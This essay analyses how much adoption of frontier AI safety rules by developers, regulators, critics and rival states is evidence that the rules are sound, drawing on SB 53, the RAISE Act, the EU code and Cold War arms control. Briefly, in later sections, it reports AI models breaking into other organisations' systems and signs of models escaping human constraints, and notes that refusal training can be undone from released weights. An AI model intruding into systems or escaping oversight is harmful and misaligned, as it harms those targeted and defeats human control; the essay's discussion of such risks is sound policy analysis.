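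SB 53 requires a company to explain how it handles catastrophic risks and then do what it said, but, as the committee noted, the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Gallagher argues that Anthropic did this. She found that the framework it wrote for California sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding protections to them. The law also allows a company to weaken its framework, as long as it publishes and justifies the change within 30 days.

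It is also uncertain whether these laws will bind developers. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that both states' laws could conflict with this effort. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so its enforcement is still untested.

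### Three rules built on the companies' own documents

The texts suggest that regulators mostly started from what the companies had written. Their agreement is therefore less impressive than if they had studied the risks separately and arrived at the same rules.

In the enacted text of *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently. The law therefore requires large developers to write a framework covering ten topics, including danger thresholds, protections, the security of model weights, the use of outside evaluators, and how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices".

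New York's legislators made the same finding in almost the same words in the final text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. According to JD Supra, Governor Hochul and legislative leaders used California's law as the basis for theirs. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* states that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

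The bill that New York's legislature first passed better reflected its own choices. As Salib described it, that bill would have required developers to put "appropriate" safeguards in place against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster, regardless of what their own frameworks required. The final text contains no such duty, and it lowers the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. New York's adoption of the final version is therefore weaker evidence of what its legislators would have chosen by themselves.

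The EU's code has a similar core. In its first commitment, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework that sorts risks into tiers and describes the protections for each. The companies' frameworks work the same way, and Williams and Freund wrote that they served as a foundation for all three sets of rules.

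| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in revenue | The same | Signatories with the most advanced models |
| What companies already did | Publish frameworks and reports on new models | The same | Set risk tiers and protections for each |
| Examples of what the rule adds | Reports to the state on risks from internal use | An office that can write further rules | Forecasts of when a model will reach the next risk tier |
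| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | – |

The code departs furthest from what companies were already doing. Independent experts led the drafting for nine months, with several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. Their endorsement is probably more independent than New York's. But the code refers to the state of the art, which ties its standard to future practice. If one leading company improves its framework, the others may have to follow, but if they all relax theirs together, it becomes harder to say what the state of the art requires.

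In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that, in the current political climate, regulators can much more easily require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without unduly slowing the industry. He had hoped that, given strong political will, legislators would treat voluntary practices as a minimum and build on them. By February 2026, he thought no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause.

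If he is right, a rule's enactment is good evidence that it is feasible, because companies were already following something like it. It is weaker evidence that the rule is sound, because legislators might have chosen it because it was feasible.

Even a regulator that writes every word of a rule itself may rely on the companies' test results, and will then repeat any mistakes in them. California's expert group noted that developers have the most complete information about their models' abilities and risks.

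### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose a developer is three times as likely to adopt a sound proposal as an unsound one. Also suppose a regulator that judges proposals independently adopts 80% of sound ones and 40% of unsound ones, making it twice as likely to adopt a sound one. If both adopt a proposal, the ratios multiply to 6, and an observer who was initially 50% confident that the proposal was sound should now be 86% confident.

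Now suppose that the regulator simply copies industry practice 75% of the time and uses its own judgement the rest of the time. Once the developer has adopted a proposal, the chance that the regulator adopts it too is:

if it is sound: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 95%

if it is unsound: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 85%

The regulator's ratio is now 95 ÷ 85, or about 1.12. The two adoptions together have a ratio of only 3.35, so the observer should be 77% confident, barely more than the 75% justified by the developer's adoption alone.

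| How often the regulator copies | Regulator's ratio | Combined ratio | Chance that the proposal is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 6 | 86% |
| 25% of the time | 1.55 | 4.64 | 82% |
| 50% of the time | 1.29 | 3.86 | 79% |
| 75% of the time | 1.12 | 3.35 | 77% |
| Always | 1 | 3 | 75% |

Adoption by more regulators adds little evidence if they copy too. If a second state copies the first 75% of the time and otherwise judges as the first one does, its adoption raises the observer's confidence only from 77% to 79%. If both regulators had judged independently, their adoption would have raised it to 92%.

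Copying doesn't weaken a refusal as evidence in the same way. A regulator that copies the developer 75% of the time refuses a proposal the developer has adopted only when it uses its own judgement. It refuses 5% of the sound proposals the developer adopts and 15% of the unsound ones, a ratio of one third, which is the same as for a regulator that never copies. This cancels the developer's ratio of 3 and returns the observer's estimate that the proposal is sound to 50%. Observers should therefore pay attention when a regulator that usually follows the industry departs from it.

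The example assumes that the regulator copies blindly. A real regulator might copy a practice because it has studied it and found it good, and its adoption would then be stronger evidence. California's legislators had an expert report and months of objections to consider, so they were not simply copying. Nobody can reliably measure how much of their decision was independent, but the wording of the finding in New York suggests that its legislators relied heavily on California's.

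### Independent witnesses

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem with scientific instruments. According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence. Two thermometers that agree should be more convincing than one thermometer read twice. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, Hartmann and Bovens (2001) used a probability model in which instruments may be unreliable to show that the thesis can fail.

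A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose each source has a 20% chance of being reliable. A reliable source always gives the right answer, while an unreliable one answers at random and says "sound" 20% of the time. If two different sources each say that a proposal is sound, the combined likelihood ratio is about 5.1. If one source says so in two separate tests, the ratio is 7.25. The repeated answer is stronger evidence because an unreliable source would say "sound" both times only 4% of the time, so a source that does is probably reliable.

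This result depends on how "unreliable" is defined. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources may be biased rather than random. Suppose each unreliable source always gives the same answer, and 20% of them always say "sound". Two different sources that agree still give a ratio of 5.1, but asking one source twice gives only 2.25, the same as asking it once.

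For safety rules, bias is usually the better assumption. An agency that wants more powers will be biased in the same direction each time it is asked, so its tenth endorsement adds little to its first. Endorsements from two agencies that want more powers may not be independent either, even if the agencies never speak to each other.

Claveau also found that when sources are only partly independent, more independence doesn't always make the evidence stronger. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* uses more realistic assumptions about error and bias, and finds that the variety-of-evidence thesis fails in considerably fewer cases than earlier models suggested. Another paper, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, concludes that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Even as a rule of thumb, it suggests that an observer choosing between another endorsement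 from the same circle and one from an outsider should usually prefer the outsider's.

*Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses why an implausible report from several independent witnesses can be more convincing than a plausible one. If two strangers pick the same unlikely suspect out of a hundred people, it probably isn't by chance. But their agreement is informative only if they haven't conferred. California and New York both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Two legislatures would be unlikely to choose both numbers independently, and one text is modelled on the other, so the match is evidence of copying rather than evidence that the numbers are right.

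### When agreement reflects knowledge

By late 2026 companies, legislators and many campaigners agreed that frontier developers should have safety frameworks. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller offers a way to judge such agreement when nobody can directly check the shared view. He argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge if knowledge is the best explanation for it, and gives three conditions that make this likely. The people who agree must use the same standards of evidence, several different lines of evidence must support their view, and they must be socially diverse, so that a shared bias is unlikely to explain the agreement.

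Miller's conditions were meant for scientists, but they are useful here. Frameworks meet the diversity condition best. SB 53's supporters included trade unions, parents' groups, AI safety researchers and the University of California, and few biases would be common to all of them. Frameworks meet the standards condition less well, because companies set their own danger thresholds and test for them differently. They meet the evidence condition least well. There has been no catastrophe to test them against, and Gallagher notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described their effectiveness as uncertain.

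Miller also warns that people may form a consensus for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. In 1956 leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about how much was safe. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

Legislators often agree on a bill for different reasons, and doing so isn't dishonest. The California Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. Some senators may have thought the bill would prevent disasters, while others may have thought it was harmless or the most they could get. Miller's account of consensus allows for this, since members of a group can accept a position together without each believing it. The vote is good evidence that the senators found the bill acceptable, but much weaker evidence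 that they thought it would work.

### When those who gain ask for less

Beneficiaries' responses still provide some evidence. In the earlier example, a beneficiary's refusal lowered the chance that a proposal was sound from 50% to 20%. Support for a version that gives the beneficiary less can be just as informative.

Suppose an audit firm has to comment on two bills. The first requires yearly outside audits, and the firm would endorse it almost regardless of its merits. The second requires companies to publish their test results but creates no work for auditors. Suppose the firm would endorse the second bill 40% of the time if it is sound and 10% of the time if it is not. Its endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise a 50% probability that the bill is sound to 80%.

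The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter are a real but mixed example. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, as its drafters would be expected to, and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. But they also urged the European Commission to keep the number of companies under the strictest rules to between about 5 and 15, and to raise the computing threshold if necessary, because hundreds of models might otherwise soon be covered. They would have had little reason to ask for this if they had wanted only to make their own work more important. The request is fair evidence that they thought the rules suited the most advanced models and would be excessive for the rest.

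Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in 2024 is harder to interpret. Signing the bill would have given him his first-in-the-nation law a year earlier and created a state board to oversee frontier developers. But some of the largest companies in his state opposed the bill, so he also had something to gain by refusing. The veto is therefore weaker evidence against the bill than it would be if signing would clearly have helped him. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed a law that still focused on the largest models, which suggests that this objection was not decisive.

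A beneficiary that accepts less may still value what it gave up. California's legislators gave up audits and a tenfold higher fine to satisfy SB 53's opponents. Their concession is evidence that they preferred the weaker law to none, but not that they thought audits and the higher fine were useless.

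## Adoption by opponents and rival states

Legislators and auditors have reasons to welcome safety rules, so their support is less surprising than support from a former critic or from a country that competes with the one proposing the rule.

### Three kinds of opponent

An ideological opponent may come round, as when a politician who dismissed a danger backs a law against it. A rival state may accept a rule that binds both countries. Or a rival state may welcome a rule that binds only the other country, as Chinese officials might if the United States limited how much computing power its own developers could use. Some invented figures show how much these cases can differ as evidence:

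| Who adopts | If the rule is sound | If it is unsound | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is sound, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A critic who changes his mind | 20% | 4% | 5 | 83% |
| A rival state that would also be bound | 24% | 6% | 4 | 80% |
| A rival state that would not be bound | 95% | 93% | 1.02 | Just over 50% |

A critic who adopts a safety proposal risks looking inconsistent and losing allies, and a rival state that accepts a rule binding both sides gives up the chance to go ahead alone. A rival that praises a rule binding only others gives up nothing, and would gain from a slower competitor even if the rule prevented no accidents. But its praise isn't evidence that the rule is bad either, since it would praise a good rule too.

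A rule can formally bind both sides and still favour one. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush, the United States used arms control to pursue a competitive advantage while justifying its aims in the language of strategic stability. Scholars have similarly argued that in the talks of the 1970s, Washington tried to limit the Soviet Union's larger numbers of weapons while leaving its own advanced technology unrestricted. American acceptance of such terms was therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it looked.

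### Why opponents' agreement is hard to explain by interest

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985), a working paper published in a journal the following year, examines when competition between interested parties brings out the truth, as people often assume it does. In its model, the parties can withhold information, but the decision maker can verify whatever they provide.

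Suppose a developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, which it can publish or hide but can't fake. A sceptical regulator assumes that a hidden score is a bad one, so a developer with a score of 100 publishes it. The regulator then knows that any hidden score is below 100, so a developer with 90 publishes too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. The regulator learns the truth from a single biased source, but only because it knows that the score exists and what the developer wants. A trusting regulator, which assumes that a hidden score is average, learns only the scores that are above average.

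If a campaign group has the same test results as the developer and wants the regulator to block the model, it will publish any score the developer hides, so even a trusting regulator learns everything. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can replace the decision maker's own knowledge and scepticism. In other settings, the decision maker may need both competition and scepticism. Competition is a weaker check on AI developers because critics seldom see their internal test results.

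In the model in *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022), the parties can lie, but larger lies carry larger penalties. Having two opposed parties speak in public, one after the other, is the only simple arrangement he considers that reliably produces the truth without waste. The first party's report determines how much the second must prove.

A simplified example shows why neither side lies. A company wants a regulator to approve a model, and a critic wants it refused. The regulator should approve if the model's safety margin is above zero. Winning is worth 10 points to each side, and each side loses 1 point for every unit by which it exaggerates the margin. If the company reports a margin of +5, the regulator will refuse only if the critic reports less than −5. If the margin really is +5, the critic would have to exaggerate by more than 10 units, so it would lose more points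 by lying than it would gain by winning. If the margin is really −2, the company loses 7 points by reporting +5, but the critic can still get the model refused by exaggerating by just over 3 units. The company therefore gains nothing by lying.

Two parties with similar interests can instead agree beforehand on what to say. Vaccari also notes that when lying carries no penalty, parties are believable only when they recommend the option they are biased against. Statements against interest are considered credible for the same reason.

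The same idea explains why agreement between opponents is informative. Suppose each party accepts 80% of sound rules. Also suppose that an unsound rule only moves an advantage from one side to the other, and that each party accepts 90% of the unsound rules that favour it and 10% of those that favour its opponent.

| Who accepts | Share of sound rules | Share of unsound rules | Chance that the rule is sound, starting from 50% |
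|---|---|---|---|
| One party | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Two parties with the same interests | 64% | 41% | 61% |
| Two parties with opposed interests | 64% | 9% | 88% |

An ally's agreement adds no evidence that a rule is good, because whatever attracted one party to a bad rule would attract the other. Opponents rarely both gain from a bad rule, so their agreement is much harder to explain by self-interest alone. But opponents can both gain from a rule that harms a third party. For example, the two leading AI powers might both favor a rule that kept other countries from catching up.

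Opponents can also agree on a text because it requires nothing. Suppose there are 100 sound rules, 100 unsound ones and 100 empty ones, and that each party signs 95% of the empty ones. The two opponents would then both accept 64 sound rules, 9 unsound ones and about 90 empty ones. Their agreement would still nearly rule out a trick that favors one side, but a text they both signed would have a 55% chance of being empty. Diplomats are good at finding words that every government can sign, so observers should check what a joint declaration requires before they give weight to who signed it.

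### How people discount an opponent's proposal

Most people give an opponent's proposal too little credit, a tendency psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the late 1980s Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described an experiment in which researchers asked pedestrians in the United States about a proposal for both superpowers to cut their nuclear arms drastically. The researchers attributed the same proposal to different people.

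| Supposed author | Share who thought it favoured the US or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Gorbachev's name cost the proposal 36 percentage points compared with the analysts, while Reagan's added only 10.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found the same effect in an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli-written plan lower when the researchers told them it was Palestinian. Both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side. Jewish hawks even thought a proposal from their own dovish government was relatively bad for their people, while Jewish doves didn't.

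An opponent's acceptance may have a similar effect. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession Israel had offered. Their ratings of the same offer depended on whether they read that the other side had accepted or refused it.

Some discounting is reasonable. As *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out, a person who is unsure what a proposal is worth can sensibly consider who supports it. How much this should matter depends on whether the two sides' interests conflict on the issue. Suppose each side would gain from half of all proposals, and an opponent supports exactly those it gains from:

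| How the two sides' gains are related | Both gain | Only they gain | Only we gain | Neither gains | Chance that we gain, if they support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Unrelated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Mostly opposed | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 20% |

An opponent's support for a proposal should not affect our view of it if the two sides' gains are unrelated, and should count in its favor if the sides mostly share the gains. The pedestrians would have been right to mark Gorbachev's proposal down so heavily only if nuclear cuts mostly helped one side at the other's expense. That is doubtful, since both countries would have suffered terribly in a nuclear war.

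The pedestrian experiment can't show whether people devalue opponents' proposals too much, because nobody knows how a rational pedestrian would have answered. Better evidence comes from studies in which people devalued proposals that were hardly ambiguous, or that came from someone they didn't regard as an opponent. At Stanford University, for example, students thought more highly of the university's plan to sell its South African investments when it was hypothetical than after the university announced it.

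### What Soviet acceptance of inspectors showed

In 1981 Reagan proposed that neither superpower should have any land-based intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had been deploying such missiles since 1976, while the United States would only have had to cancel a deployment planned for late 1983. Many observers thought the offer was a publicity exercise, and the Kremlin rejected it as a "propaganda ploy".

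In December 1987 Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which went further by also banning shorter-range land-based missiles, those with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty also let each country send inspectors to the other's missile bases at short notice and station them permanently outside a missile factory. Earlier Soviet leaders had dismissed such inspections as spying.

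The Americans would have learned little from a signature alone, because a government that planned to hide missiles could sign as easily as an honest one. Accepting inspectors is much riskier for a dishonest government, because they might find the hidden missiles. Suppose 90% of honest governments and 75% of dishonest ones would sign a treaty without inspections. A signature then raises the chance that a government is honest from 50% to 55%. If 50% of honest governments and 10% of dishonest ones would accept inspectors, acceptance raises that chance from 50% to 83%.

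In this example, only half of the honest governments accept, because inspectors may also see secrets unrelated to the treaty. The United States had this worry when Soviet negotiators agreed to very broad inspections. It asked for narrower ones because its agencies didn't want Soviet visitors at sensitive sites.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, uses archives and interviews to trace how American leaders reacted. In December 1985 Reagan still thought that Gorbachev was pursuing traditional Soviet goals. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, gradually changed their minds during 1987, and Gorbachev's acceptance of the American terms for the treaty was a major reason. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's proposals for competitive elections persuaded them further in 1988. The treaty combined inspections with unequal cuts,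 so it is hard to isolate the effect of the inspections.

Others drew different conclusions from the same events. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defence until late 1987, agreed that Gorbachev "gave us precisely the kind of treaty that the President had sought", but insisted that this did not mean the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive plans. American intelligence agencies, which judged Soviet intentions mainly by Soviet weapons, regarded Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics to relieve a weak economy and did not revise their view until mid-1989.

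An observer can reasonably remain suspicious after a costly signal. With a likelihood ratio of 5, someone who initially put the chance that Gorbachev was sincere at 5% should have raised it, but only to 21%. Weinberger seems to have treated the treaty as irrelevant to Gorbachev's sincerity, which is harder to defend.

Reagan relied heavily on evidence that Gorbachev could provide with little sacrifice. He met Gorbachev at four summits, came to like him and trusted him partly for that reason. Yarhi-Milo found the same habit in Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, who met Adolf Hitler three times in 1938. Chamberlain came away with the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Since the habit that led Reagan to trust a reformer also led Chamberlain to trust Hitler, personal impressions are a poor substitute for inspectors.

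A leader's willingness to take risks at home may be more informative. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, studied nine Soviet attempts at reassurance during the Cold War and concluded that American officials believed them when Soviet leaders endangered their own political position, for instance by acting against the military's interests. Gorbachev found a way to reduce that danger. According to the National Security Archive, he adopted a disarmament plan that his own military had helped draft, and announced it in January 1986. One of his advisers said this "trapped" the military into supporting very deep cuts.

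### Why sincere states often stay silent

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one. A public vow to defend a territory makes it hard for a leader to back down, but a leader who means it loses nothing by making it. Most ways of showing peaceful intentions have drawbacks even for states that are sincere. For example, a country that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour is also weaker against all the others.

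Yoder argues that signing an arms control agreement is a credible sign of a state's good intentions only if the agreement favours the other side. Otherwise a hostile state would sign it too, for the advantage it brings. The INF Treaty's unequal cuts meet this condition, at least in the number of missiles. But a peaceful state may also refuse such terms, because they leave it more exposed. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a state is hostile, just as a company's refusal is weak evidence that a rule is bad.

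Yoder adds that a rising state's cooperation is especially hard to interpret. While the state is weak, it has good reason to cooperate whatever it plans to do later, because early hostility could provoke stronger states into holding it back. He gives China in the early 2000s as an example. American observers could see it cooperating with existing institutions, but they knew that a hostile China would have done the same while its economy was catching up.

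### Trump's change of tone

In the autumn of 2026 President Trump looked like an ideological opponent who was changing his mind. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Two weeks later he signed the White House accord, and on 4 October he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

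He may have learned something that worried him. The companies' own models had broken into other organisations' systems that year, and a president hears more about such incidents than the public does. If so, his change of tone is evidence that the danger is real, because he had committed himself to the opposite view.

But he also had political reasons to change. The midterm elections took place on 3 November, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted. The companies had made agreement easy by offering him an accord that one of them had drafted. A president who still thought the danger was a hoax could have accepted it to reassure voters, without imposing anything on the industry.

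The "guardrails" he accepted are also vague, and could mean anything from a voluntary audit to a licence that the government can withdraw. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). So he had come to accept that AI needed some management, but still rejected rules that would bind developers.

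Suppose a president who had become convinced of the danger would talk this way 80% of the time, and an unconvinced one facing the same voters would do so 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so hearing him talk this way would raise the probability that he is convinced from, say, 50% to 57%. His words are even weaker evidence that any particular rule would work. Signing a law that let the government stop a dangerous release, over the objections of companies that support him, would be much stronger evidence that he was convinced.

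### China's adoption of frontier-risk language

Chinese institutions have also taken up ideas once more common among American developers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets danger thresholds for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

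The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

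The essay is better evidence of what Chinese officials believe than a speech at an international summit would be, because the journal exists mainly to guide the party's own members. But it doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. The promised legislation could require a greater sacrifice, though the government has other reasons to want it. Yoder notes that it is often hard to tell which issue motivates a cooperative act. A government that wants to control what its citizens read would regulate AI even if it didn't fear a catastrophe.

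A decision by the Chinese developer Moonshot shows more, because the company gave up some of its model's performance. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A company indifferent to misuse would have had less reason to accept a lower score. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking. Moonshot also published the model's weights on 4 November, which lets other people try to train the missing skills back in.

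None of this is acceptance of a rule that binds both countries. Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call, and Chinese support for limits on American developers alone would show almost nothing. Acceptance of a mutual pause would show more, but the pause would require more of the country that was ahead. China's best public models are some months behind the American ones, so a pause that gave it time to catch up could appeal to the Chinese government even if it had no interest in safety. Competitive advantage would be a less plausible reason for the United States to accept the same pause.

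American legislators could also make the pedestrians' mistake and dismiss a Chinese proposal because it is Chinese. An AI that escaped human control could harm both countries, so the gains from preventing this are probably mostly shared, and Chinese support for a mutual rule should count somewhat in the rule's favour. More suspicion is reasonable on military uses of AI, where one country's gain is more often the other's loss.

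### Could one country's restraint convince another?

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals that expected such a threat might be tempted to attack first. A promise not to pose one would be hard to make credible because the gains from dominance might be enormous. A penalty that would deter a government today might seem trivial to one with overwhelming power, and other countries might no longer be able to impose it. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

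Private assurances from diplomats are weak evidence, because an insincere government can give them as easily as a sincere one. Patell and Guest think they still have some value, because regular contact can show whether a government's aims are changing and gives both sides a chance to negotiate firmer commitments. The United States could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave. That would be a weak signal, even if officials could get round it.

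Complete reassurance would require what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the threatening use of AI impossible. For example, the United States might build only systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when ordered to. Nobody yet knows how to make a system refuse reliably. The guarantee would also have to cover any weapons the AI helped scientists invent and any later AI systems it helped build.

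They are more hopeful when a rival is uncertain whether the United States would achieve dominance through AI. Suppose the rival would attack if it saw more than a 10% chance that the United States would use AI to destroy it. It sees a 50% chance that such dominance is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would achieve it if so, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it. The overall chance is 15%, so the rival attacks. If modest signals of restraint lowered the last figure from 60% to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 7.5% and the rival would hold back. If the rival were certain that the United States would achieve dominance, the same signals would only lower the overall chance to 30%, and the rival would still attack.

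Inspection would help, as it did with missiles in 1987, but AI is harder to inspect. A rival would need to know that the systems it was shown had the promised limits, but anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests. The rival would also need to know that no secret systems existed, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. Any government would dislike giving a rival that much access, so agreeing to it would be far better evidence of restraint than signing another declaration.
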